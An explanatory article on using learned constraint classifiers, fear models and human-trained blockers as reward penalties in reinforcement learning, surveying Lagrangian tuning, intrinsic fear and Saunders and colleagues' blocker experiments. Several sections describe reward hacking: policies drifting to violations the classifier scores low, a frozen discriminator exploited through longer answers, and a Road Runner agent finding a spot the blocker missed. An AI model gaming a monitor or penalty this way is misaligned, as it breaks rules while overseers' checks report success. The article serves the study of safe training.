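# Learned constraint classifiers as penalties in reinforcement learning

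## How a classifier's score becomes a penalty

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, making behaviour that earns more reward more likely. A constraint classifier is a neural network that scores how likely a state, an action or a piece of output is to break a rule. Subtracting that score from the reward penalises behaviour that the classifier flags, so training makes that behaviour less likely. Researchers have applied the technique to game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models, mostly for rules that are hard to write as a formula. However, the classifier only approximates the rule, and training favours behaviour that breaks the rule but still gets a low score.

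OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines a policy as an agent's rule for choosing actions. A robot's policy turns joint angles and speeds into motor commands, while a language model is itself a policy that chooses its output. A state describes the situation at one moment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The agent receives numerical rewards along the way, and training adjusts the policy's numerical parameters to maximize the expected total reward. The task reward is the reward for doing the task, before any penalty. A constraint is a further requirement on how the agent does the task, such as avoiding dangerous driving while reaching a destination quickly.

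### Rules that are easier to recognise than to write

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a motorway. The car must keep a safe distance from other cars, but that distance depends on traffic and weather. A gap that is safe in slow, dense traffic and good weather is dangerous in fast, sparse traffic and bad weather. A programmer could write a formula for the distance with terms for speed, rain and congestion, but it would still be wrong in some situations. Yet an experienced driver who watches a clip of the merge can usually tell whether it was safe.

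An evaluator's judgement can serve as training data. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) starts from the problem that aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes are hard to capture in a cost function, although an evaluator can label them. The method cuts each trajectory into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Every state inherits its segment's label, and a neural network learns from these labels to classify states as safe or unsafe. Unsafe states are always labelled correctly, but a safe state is mislabelled if it shares a segment with an unsafe one, so the classifier flags some permitted behaviour. Labels can also come from a game-playing agent's own disasters or, in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, from demonstrations by experts who obey the rule.

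A yes-or-no label also lets a designer set a limit on how often a behaviour occurs. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns characters in video games, describes an agent that jumps too often while crossing a map. A designer has little idea how many points to deduct for a jump. But if the label is 1 when the agent jumps and 0 when it does not, its average, suitably rescaled, is the probability of jumping, and the designer can limit that to, say, 10%. This only requires a way to detect the behaviour, which a classifier can provide where ordinary code cannot.

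### The constrained problem and the penalised reward

The standard formulation, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out for any number of constraints, keeps reward and cost apart. Write R(π) for the total task reward that policy π earns on average, and C(π) for its average total cost. The constrained problem is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ α

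Here α is the largest average cost the designer will accept. If α is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard, meaning the agent must never break it. A larger α makes the constraint soft, so some trajectories may exceed the limit as long as others fall far enough below it.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the usual step is to fold the cost into the reward. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the penalised reward as

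r − λc

where r is the task reward and c the cost. The penalty weight λ sets how many points of reward one unit of cost is worth. When a constraint classifier supplies the cost, c is its score, either the raw probability or a 0 or 1 after rounding.

A small example shows what λ has to do. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 10 points and the permitted route earns 7. The classifier scores the shortcut 0.9 and the permitted route 0.1. The permitted route comes out ahead only if 7 − 0.1λ is greater than 10 − 0.9λ, which means that λ must exceed 3/0.8, or 3.75. In general, the break-even value of λ is the reward gap divided by the score gap:

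λ > (reward of violation − reward of permitted behaviour) / (score of violation − score of permitted behaviour)

The condition depends on the difference between two scores. A classifier that scores violations at 0.9 and permitted behaviour at 0.8 needs a far larger λ than one that scores them at 0.9 and 0.1, although both classifiers rank them correctly. If the violation earns more reward and scores no higher than the permitted behaviour, no value of λ is large enough.

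The simplest choice is to fix λ before training. Tessler and colleagues tried this on six simulated robots whose motors were to use no more than 25% torque on average. The simulator measures torque exactly, so the results show how hard it is to choose λ even without classifier error. With λ set to 0.1, four of the robots met the limit and two did not. One of the four, a running robot called HalfCheetah, met the limit but failed at its task, and its reward fell from 2,989.5 without a penalty to −0.4.

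The alternative is to let λ move during training, as a Lagrange multiplier. After each round the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η(C(π) − α))

The step size η is small, so λ changes more slowly than the policy. The penalty grows while cost exceeds α and shrinks once cost falls below it. With this rule, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547.1, about half its unpenalised reward, and used 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit.

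The rule tends to overshoot, as the shortcut example shows. Suppose α is 0.2, η is 1, and the policy switches at once to whichever route has the higher penalized reward. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.7 per round while the policy takes the shortcut, reaching 4.2 after six rounds. The policy then switches to the permitted route, whose score of 0.1 is below the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 per round. After five more rounds, λ is 3.7, the shortcut again has the higher penalized reward, and the violations return. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace violations during training to such oscillations. Their method adjusts λ according to the current excess and how fast the constraint cost is changing, as well as the accumulated excess.

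That correction helps in some settings and not in others. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared fixed multipliers, the plain update and a version of the corrected update on eight simulated tasks, and no method was best on all of them. On a task in which a robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost limit of 10, the plain update had an average cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62. The corrected update had a return of 22.34, but its cost was 27.47. When the limit was raised to 25, all three methods exceeded it on that task. Individual runs also varied a good deal, so tuning λ with these updates does not guarantee that a given policy will meet the limit, even if the method meets it on average.

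Training can also fail when several constraints apply at once. Ubisoft found that the multiplier of an unsatisfied constraint keeps rising, which destabilises training if the constraint is impossible to meet. In a test with five constraints, the agent became so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal.

### Discouraging and preventing

After the agent takes a forbidden action, the classifier scores it, and the next update makes the action less likely. Some violations therefore have to happen during training, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or injure people nearby while it learns. Their algorithm limits each update so that the policy stays close to satisfying the constraints throughout training, but it still constrains average cost rather than individual actions.

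An action filter checks each action before the system executes it. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018), the policy proposes an action, a second network determines which actions the current state allows, and the system executes the allowed action nearest to the proposal. A robot about to drive into a wall turns aside instead. Pham and colleagues chose this design because penalties were hard to balance, with low ones leading to reckless movement and high ones discouraging exploration. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls such mechanisms safety shields and lists them separately from methods that use a multiplier.

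A filter has to run at every step for as long as the agent is in use, whereas a penalty is needed only during training, while the policy learns from it. How well a filter prevents violations also depends on the limits it enforces. Pham and colleagues learn those limits from examples, in parallel with the policy, so their filter can also miss a violation if nothing like it was in the data.

### Why training finds the classifier's mistakes

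Suppose the agent explores and finds a second forbidden shortcut that also earns 10 points. The classifier was trained on few examples like it and scores it only 0.3. This violation is nearly missed, and would be missed with a cut-off at 0.5. The shortcut's score is 0.2 above the permitted route's, so λ must now exceed 3/0.2, or 15. The table gives the penalised reward at a λ just above each of the two break-even values. It also includes standing still and a variant of the permitted route that triggers a false alarm.

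| Behaviour | Task reward | Classifier score | Penalised reward, λ = 4 | Penalised reward, λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut | 10 | 0.9 | 6.4 | −4.4 |
| Second forbidden shortcut | 10 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Permitted route | 7 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Permitted route, false alarm | 7 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 4, the second shortcut, a violation the classifier misses, earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms sample many behaviours and make those with higher reward more probable, so the policy shifts towards this shortcut. The agent doesn't need to represent the classifier or intend to fool it for this to happen. The outcome is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the measured reward without doing what the designer intended.

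Raising λ to 16 makes the permitted route the best option again, but only narrowly. When the classifier wrongly flags that route, however, standing still now yields more reward. A large λ magnifies the classifier's errors, whether its scores are too high or too low.

A Lagrange multiplier doesn't solve the problem either, because it responds to the classifier's score and not to the violation itself. With the limit α at 0.2, the second shortcut's score exceeds the limit by 0.1 per round, so λ would need more than a hundred rounds to rise from 4 to above 15. If the classifier had scored that shortcut 0.15, which is below the limit, λ would fall even though the agent broke the rule on every attempt.

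A classifier's accuracy on its original test data can mislead. A classifier may miss only one violation in a hundred on that data, but training with the penalty favours the type of violation it misses, and after enough training that type may account for nearly all of the policy's violations. The relevant measure is on-policy accuracy, meaning the classifier's accuracy on behaviour produced by the policy now in training.

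On-policy accuracy tends to fall even when the policy has no easy loophole to exploit. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this problem in reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The network is trained on answers from an early version of the language model, and as training changes the model, its answers become less like those examples. The scores keep rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or drops. If the network cannot represent human preferences perfectly, more data from the early model would not fix this, because the best fit to the old answers is generally not the best fit to the new ones. The same reasoning applies to a constraint classifier. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit on their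 learned cost also stays within it on the true cost, assuming that the labelled data cover every state. They also point out that a changing policy reaches states the classifier has not seen, where the classifier is prone to err.

### Retraining, and the special case of discriminators

The obvious fix is to train the classifier alongside the policy. The policy produces new behaviour, a person or an automated system labels it, the classifier learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the updated score. In the example, a few labelled cases of the second shortcut might raise its score from 0.3 to 0.9, and a λ of 4 would then be enough again. This creates a feedback loop, since each policy determines the training data for the next classifier, which then shapes the next policy.

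Collecting labels takes the most effort. Chirra and colleagues send the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough states absent from earlier feedback, so they make fewer queries as the policy stabilises. Ackermann and colleagues collect no new labels. They retrain the scorer on the old examples, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce than the early policy was. This improved their final policies, but reweighting cannot teach the classifier about the second shortcut if the data contain no example of it.

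A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell the policy's own behaviour from reference behaviour, such as expert demonstrations, and updated as the policy changes. It needs no separate labelling, because each label just records where a sample came from. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a discriminator D to give high values to demonstrations and low values to the policy's samples, and use log D as the reward. Log D is never positive, so it works like a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the output comes to resemble the demonstrations.

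Their experiments directly compare frozen and retrained scorers. The discriminator scored a small language model's answers on eight features, including length, and had learned to associate longer answers with the demonstrations. With the discriminator frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), compared with 532 in the demonstrations, and the AUC fell to 0.076. For a constraint classifier, AUC is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted case; here it is the probability that a demonstration scores higher than one of the policy's answers. Chance is 0.5, so at 0.076 the discriminator nearly always rated the policy's answers as more expert than the demonstrations. With regular retraining, length stayed near 648 tokens and AUC near 0.54. Excluding ties, a separate language model acting as judge preferred the retrained version's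 answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, and the frozen version's answers to the original model's 58.1% of the time.

Retraining made little difference when Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features. The two versions then scored 84.6% and 83.7%, so the benefit of retraining came from closing one particular loophole.

Unlike constraint classifiers, discriminators detect departures from the reference behaviour, whether or not those departures break any rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Right in the Right Way* that a discriminator reading raw text may rely on verbosity, word choice or formatting, and push the policy towards superficial imitation. An AUC near 0.5 is desirable for a discriminator because it means the policy has become hard to tell from the reference, but for a constraint classifier it means the penalty carries no information about violations.

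Retraining the classifier only on the latest policy's output can also undo earlier progress. Once the policy stops committing a violation, examples of it disappear from the data. The classifier may then stop detecting it, and the policy can return to it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this problem in discriminators by keeping a pool of recent comparisons and mixing them with fresh ones, in a set proportion, each time the discriminator trains. The policy itself still learns only from its current output. Because the pool is limited in size and refreshes during training, very old failures can still drop out of it.

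### Three senses of generalisation

Whether a learned constraint "generalises" can mean three things, and success at one says little about the others.

One kind of generalisation is to new situations, where the agent, the task and the kind of violation stay the same but the states are new. For example, a classifier that has learned about unsafe merging at some junctions must judge it at another. Accuracy on held-out data measures this, provided the data resemble what the policy will do.

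Reusing a learned constraint for a new agent or task is usually called transfer. Chirra and colleagues reused a learned cost function to train agents with different bodies or dynamics from scratch, without collecting further feedback. The cost function's inputs must mean the same thing for the original and new agents, so they can include the distance to an obstacle but not the angle of a joint that only one robot has.

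Classifiers have the most difficulty with new kinds of violation. A classifier that has learned to flag unsafe merging may have no basis for flagging a car that overtakes on the hard shoulder, even if the junction and the car both appeared in its training data. Optimisation makes such violations more likely than ordinary testing would suggest, because training the policy reinforces violations that earn high reward and that the classifier scores low. Retraining the classifier helps only if the source of the labels marks the new behaviour as a violation. Otherwise, the new examples enter the data as permitted behaviour, and each round of retraining lowers their score further.

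## A danger classifier trained alongside a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent can supply its own training labels, because it fails often and software can record every failure. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used such failures to train a constraint classifier while the agent was still learning. Their classifier, the fear model, estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the estimate. The method needs no human labels, only a catastrophe detector, a function that returns 1 in a catastrophic state and 0 otherwise. In a game, losing a life can serve as the signal.

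The detector could trigger a penalty without a classifier. The classifier was added because these agents learned to avoid a catastrophe, forgot about it, and then repeated it.

### How a deep Q-network forgets

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. Training shifts each estimate towards a target:

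r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent stores its steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest ones.

If the agent stored its value estimates in a table, the estimate for a cliff edge would change only when the agent returned there. In a neural network, all the estimates share the same parameters, so an update for one state also changes the others. Once the policy avoids the edge, examples of it become rare in the data and few updates correct its estimates. They can drift upwards until the agent goes over the edge again and relearns to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues call this the Sisyphean curse, and give the example of a self-driving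 car that must occasionally hit a few pedestrians to remember not to. Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem, because dangerous states make up an ever smaller share of the buffer as it grows.

More recent work supports the link between forgetting and missing data. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four successive tasks, for 500,000 steps each. An agent with a replay buffer of a million steps kept its skill at the first task until about step 1.25 million, when half of that task's data had dropped out of the buffer. An agent that discarded its data after each update lost the skill soon after the second task began. When training mixed the four tasks, both agents did about as well as when they learned each task separately, so the networks had enough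 capacity for all four.

Those agents lost a parking skill rather than the memory of a rare disaster, so a closer case is the DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023). Its performance fell sharply at around 4 million steps, which the paper attributes to the loss of experiences that had led to failure. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues also traced the recurring catastrophes of a penalised Pong agent to forgetting.

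*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes a common remedy, saving the version of the network that scored best in tests. This is enough if training ends before anyone uses the agent, but it doesn't help an agent that keeps learning during use.

### The algorithm

Intrinsic fear adds a second network and two more buffers to the DQN. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores the step in the ordinary replay buffer.
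2. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last few states of the attempt into a danger buffer. The number of states it copies is the fear radius. Earlier states go into a safe buffer. If the attempt was shorter than the fear radius, all of its states count as dangerous.
3. The DQN trains on a random sample from the replay buffer, using a penalised target.
4. The fear model trains on a batch of states, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0.

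With F(s′) for the fear model's score of the next state, the penalised target is:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the attempt ends and the target is r − λ.

Suppose an agent near a cliff can step towards the edge or away from it, and receives a reward of 0.9 either way. The discounted value of what follows is 50 if it steps towards the edge and 49 if it steps away. Without a penalty, the targets are 50.9 and 49.9, so the agent learns to step towards the edge. If the fear model scores the nearer state 0.8 and the farther one 0.1, and λ is 40, the targets become 18.9 and 45.9, so the agent learns to step away. Later updates also lower the values of states that lead to the nearer state, so the penalty has an effect beyond the danger zone.

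The algorithm never deletes anything from the danger buffer, so half of every batch for the fear model still consists of danger states even if the agent has gone a million steps without a catastrophe. The DQN can still forget to avoid these states, because its own training data contain fewer and fewer of them. But when its policy drifts back towards them, the agent receives the penalty some steps before a catastrophe, and the DQN can relearn from that.

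Early in training, the fear model has seen little data, so its scores are unreliable. The algorithm therefore increases the penalty weight linearly from zero to its full value over a set number of steps. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the weight follows a schedule fixed in advance.

Lipton and colleagues tried methods that show the DQN its old failures more often, which is simpler than training a second network, but found no improvement over the plain DQN. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a related test, which restarted some attempts from situations that had previously ended in failure. The agent moved more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

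### How much reward the penalty can cost

A penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so the best policy under the penalised reward may be a poor one for the task. Theorem 1 limits the damage. Let the task reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and write R(π) for the average reward per step under policy π. Let π* be a policy that maximises R, and suppose it spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Assume that the fear model gives a score of zero everywhere else. If π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward, then:

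R(π̃) ≥ R(π*) − λε

The proof compares the two policies' penalised rewards. A score never exceeds 1, so π* loses at most λε per step on average, and its penalised reward is at least R(π*) − λε. Because π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward, it does at least as well. Removing the penalty cannot lower its reward, so its task reward is also at least R(π*) − λε.

If the optimal policy for a task earns 0.7 per step and spends 2% of its time in the danger zone, the penalised agent is guaranteed to earn at least 0.69 per step when λ is 0.5. When λ is 40, the lower bound falls to 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, which is uninformative because the reward can't be negative. Lipton and colleagues used both penalty weights in their experiments.

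The guarantee is strongest when ε is zero, and an earlier version of the paper proved only that case. It assumed that an optimal policy never comes near a catastrophe, which is doubtful for some of the paper's own examples. A robot barber gets more reward for a closer shave, but shaving slightly too close causes injury. A vehicle rewarded for speed has a similar incentive. In tasks like these, a good policy operates close to the danger zone, so ε may be well above zero. Widening the fear radius enlarges the danger zone, which can raise ε and weaken the guarantee.

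Theorem 1 limits the lost reward but not the number of violations. The same comparison also implies that the average danger score of π̃ is no higher than that of π*, because π̃ earns no more task reward than π* but does at least as well after the penalty. This holds only when π̃ is the best possible policy under the penalised reward. It doesn't limit how many catastrophes the agent causes while it is learning, or how many a policy that isn't fully optimised would cause.

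### When the classifier is wrong

Theorem 2 replaces the perfect fear model with one learned from N examples. It compares the policy that is optimal under the learned model with the policy that is optimal under the perfect one, and limits how much worse the former does on average. The measure is again reward, this time after the perfect model's penalty. If both policies use the same discount factor, the loss is at most of the order of:

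λ × (V + log(1/δ)) / N

V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the network can fit, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The loss shrinks with more examples and grows with the penalty weight. The theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor, which keeps the classifier's errors from adding up over a long horizon but makes the agent short-sighted. According to the paper's appendix, the smaller discount factor helps only if λ times the classifier's error is greater than 1.

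The bound is useful mainly for showing how fast the loss shrinks. The appendix gives a constant of 3,200 for the classifier's average error, so with V at 1,000 and δ at 0.01, guaranteeing an average error of 0.01 would take about 320 million examples. A rate of 1/N also normally requires a network that could in principle fit the true labels perfectly, as well as independent examples, and successive states in a game are far from independent.

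A more serious difficulty is that the theorem requires the classifier to be accurate on the states visited by the policy that is optimal against that same classifier. This is the on-policy accuracy described in the previous section, at the end of training. That policy can only be found once the classifier has been trained, so its states cannot be in the classifier's training data.

Lipton and colleagues address part of this problem in the appendix. They assume that each new classifier learns from states visited by the policy optimised against the previous classifier, and they add a term for how far the visited states shift between the two rounds. That term can be large. If an update moves 5% of the policy's time to states it did not visit before, the two distributions of visited states differ by 0.1 in total, 0.05 for the states it left and 0.05 for the new ones. With λ at 40, the extra loss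 allowed is then at least 4, while the task reward never exceeds 1. Lipton and colleagues expect the shift to shrink as the classifier settles, which is plausible. But the method is meant for policies that oscillate, and a small change in scores can be enough to switch a policy from one route to another.

The algorithm also samples differently than the appendix assumes. Its buffers mix states from every policy since the start of training, and half of each batch is danger states, however rare they really are. If danger states make up 1% of what the agent visits, a state that is equally common in both buffers will score about 0.5, although its real chance of being a danger state is 1%. The score is therefore better treated as a relative rating than as a probability, and it tends to produce false alarms.

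In practice, intrinsic fear relies more on the catastrophe detector than on the theorem. If the policy leads the agent into a dangerous region that the fear model scores low, the agent will eventually have a catastrophe there. The detector registers the catastrophe, the algorithm adds the states leading up to it to the danger buffer, and training raises their scores. The algorithm can therefore correct a missed violation, but only after at least one catastrophe of that kind, and often after many.

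### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues designed the first game, Adventure Seeker, to expose forgetting. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, with positions from 0 to 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of a similar size. The reward equals the player's position. Going past either end counts as a fall and ends the attempt. The solution is simply to move right below some threshold and left above it. The plain DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. With a fear radius of 5, a λ of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 moves, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts.

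In Cart-Pole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and a catastrophe occurs when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The plain DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Some agents with intrinsic fear had a few hundred and then survived for millions of steps, but others trained with the same settings failed.

The fear model's score rose earlier before danger in the successful runs than in the failed ones. In the failed runs, it rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. In the successful runs, the model often gave intermediate scores, between 0.1 and 0.5, to states that were only mildly dangerous. Lipton and colleagues increased the fear radius to 20 so that similar states would appear in both buffers and receive intermediate scores. They concluded that a radius that is too small makes the method useless, because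 the penalty applies only where a catastrophe is already inevitable. They often got the best results with a larger radius than their knowledge of the game suggested.

On Cart-Pole, a wide radius also made training unstable at the start. Early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, so a radius of 20 counted every state in them as dangerous. Phasing in λ over a million steps solved this.

Averaged over five runs, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than the plain DQN on both of these games. The comparison also included a DQN variant that learns the value of the policy it is following, to test whether the failures came from training on data from old policies. The failures persisted with this variant.

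The other three games are Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. In Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for air. With a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5, intrinsic fear raised the reward considerably but left the catastrophe rate about the same. The agents seemed to have fewer catastrophes early on and more later, in exchange for a higher score, possibly because the penalty was below the break-even value. Five steps in the danger zone reduced the reward by at most 2.5 units, which shooting a few more fish might offset.

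In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear also did better than the plain DQN. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. This is evidence that the penalty speeds up learning when rewards are rare, since it gives the agent something to learn from before its first crossing. The result is weak evidence about forgetting, because the plain DQN never learned to cross.

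The evidence that intrinsic fear prevents repeated catastrophes comes mostly from the two simple games. The Atari results average only three runs each, and Seaquest shows that a danger penalty can improve the score without making the agent safer. Each fear model trained alongside the agent that used it, so the results don't show whether a fear model that has already been trained would protect a different agent.

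### What a permanent record costs

Whether a state leads to catastrophe within 20 steps depends on the agent's policy, as Lipton and colleagues note. Early in training, an agent may drop the pole from a slight tilt that it later learns to correct easily, but the states recorded before then stay in the danger buffer. As the agent improves, some of the old labels become false alarms, and the safe buffer can only partly offset them with similar states that turned out well.

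*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) keeps a memory of the unsafe states that the previous round's policy reached, and adds a cost to any state that resembles them. Each update must also keep the new policy close to the old one, so that the stored states stay relevant. In simulated running tasks, the method kept the average cost below its limit throughout training. However, a memory of recent violations may contain few examples of those the agent stopped committing long ago, which are the ones a DQN forgets.

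Their theory also bounds the expected cost of the next policy, and therefore how far that cost can exceed the limit. The two theorems on intrinsic fear give no such bound. The bound is looser when the update is allowed to change the policy more, and it applies only to the average cost.

Neither kind of memory contains dangers the agent has never met. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, try to cover these by adding uncertainty to the fear score. Several networks predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation, and the score is a weighted sum of the predicted danger and the networks' uncertainty. An unfamiliar situation can therefore raise the score even if no similar crash is on record. In training, the score is a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. If it passes a threshold while the car is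 driving, an expert or a fallback controller takes over. But the uncertainty term averages each network's estimate of its own error range and does not measure how much the networks disagree. If every network predicts a narrow range for a state absent from its training data, the score can stay low.

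## A classifier that imitates a human overseer

Intrinsic fear learns about a danger only after the agent has run into it. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, so they had a person check every action the agent proposed in the game and block the catastrophic ones before they took effect. A neural network called the blocker then learned from these decisions and took over from the person. The overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe, but only actions that are unacceptable even at the start of training qualify. For example, a car that is still learning may drive slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

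### From human decisions to an automatic block

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a simpler version for an agent on a grid with lava pits. If the agent tries to step into a pit, it stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. It gets no signal that a person intervened, so the learning algorithm can't distinguish the lava from a wall that carries a large penalty for touching it. A program can store every blocked move on a small grid in a table, but a video game has far too many possible screens, so a classifier has to generalise from examples.

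Saunders and colleagues trained their agents in three stages. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game while software recorded each screen, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The game then paused while the blocker trained on these records. Finally, the blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

When an action is blocked, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a large negative reward in place of whatever the safe action earned. Saunders and colleagues chose the safe action differently in each game. In Pong it was always "up", which moves the paddle away from a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, with a penalty for each rejected choice, and the blocker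 always allowed the action it scored as least dangerous.

This works only if a last-moment correction can avert the catastrophe, as it could in all three games. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

### Why the threshold starts low

The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the action if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts very low, which causes many false alarms, and is raised until the agent can learn the game.

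A false alarm replaces a permitted action with another safe one and wrongly penalises the agent. This slows learning, and frequent false alarms can prevent it. A missed violation is a catastrophe, and even one defeats the purpose of the method. Since the same score triggers both the block and the penalty, an action the blocker misses also keeps its full reward. If that reward is high, the agent can learn to repeat the action, so one gap in the blocker can lead to thousands of catastrophes.

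### Results in three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and colleagues also trained a comparison agent that began under the same human oversight but afterwards received only the penalty, without having its actions blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward gained by causing a catastrophe could outweigh it.

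| Game | Catastrophe | Labelled frames | Penalty only | Blocking and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle enters a zone at the bottom | About 20,000 | Under 100 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own barriers | About 40,000 | Under 200,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on level 1 | 20,000 | Under 16,000 catastrophes | 1 death per 10,000 frames |

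The penalty-only figures are upper limits read from the scales of the published graphs. In all three games, the penalised agent had far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero. The blocked agents also learned faster and reached higher rewards.

The evidence that forgetting caused the penalised Pong agent's relapses comes from the blocked agent. Saunders and colleagues found that, after mastering the game, this agent still proposed a catastrophic action about once every 80 games while it was learning, but never did after they switched off both learning and random choice of actions. The blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is training.

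The Space Invaders comparison is a less fair test of the penalty. The learning algorithm there reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting a barrier could be no larger than the reward for hitting one invader. The penalty may have been below the break-even value.

The Pong blocker also transferred to agents it had not been trained on, including agents with other network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents still mastered the game.

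### The blocker that failed in Road Runner

In Pong, whether a move is catastrophic depends almost entirely on the paddle's position and direction, and about 120 examples of catastrophes were enough to train a very small network. Catastrophes in Road Runner are more varied because the coyote chasing the player can catch it in different parts of the screen, many of which may be missing from 20,000 labelled frames.

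The Road Runner agent could also gain from dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it replayed part of level 1, where it could earn more points than on the unfamiliar level 2. The agent therefore had an incentive to repeat any death that the blocker failed to prevent.

An early version of the blocker seemed to work for most of the training run. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight, even though the blocker had not changed. A test that ended at 15 million frames would have missed this failure. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think this position looked too different from the training examples for the network to detect the danger.

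Saunders and colleagues then checked the training labels, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes, and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 for an agent with no oversight. This suggests that label errors had caused many of the deaths. But the repaired blocker still let some deaths through, and it too was frozen while the agent kept learning. They suggest having the person do more rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes, but they didn't test this.

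The Road Runner failure also points to a limit of the Pong transfer test. The Pong agent had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone in earlier training, but ordinary Pong gives no points for it. The transfer therefore tested whether the blocker could handle many attempted violations, but was a weaker test of whether it could withstand an agent that gains reward by finding its mistakes.

### What rare violations cost to label

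Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time to label one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must check for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours of labeling.

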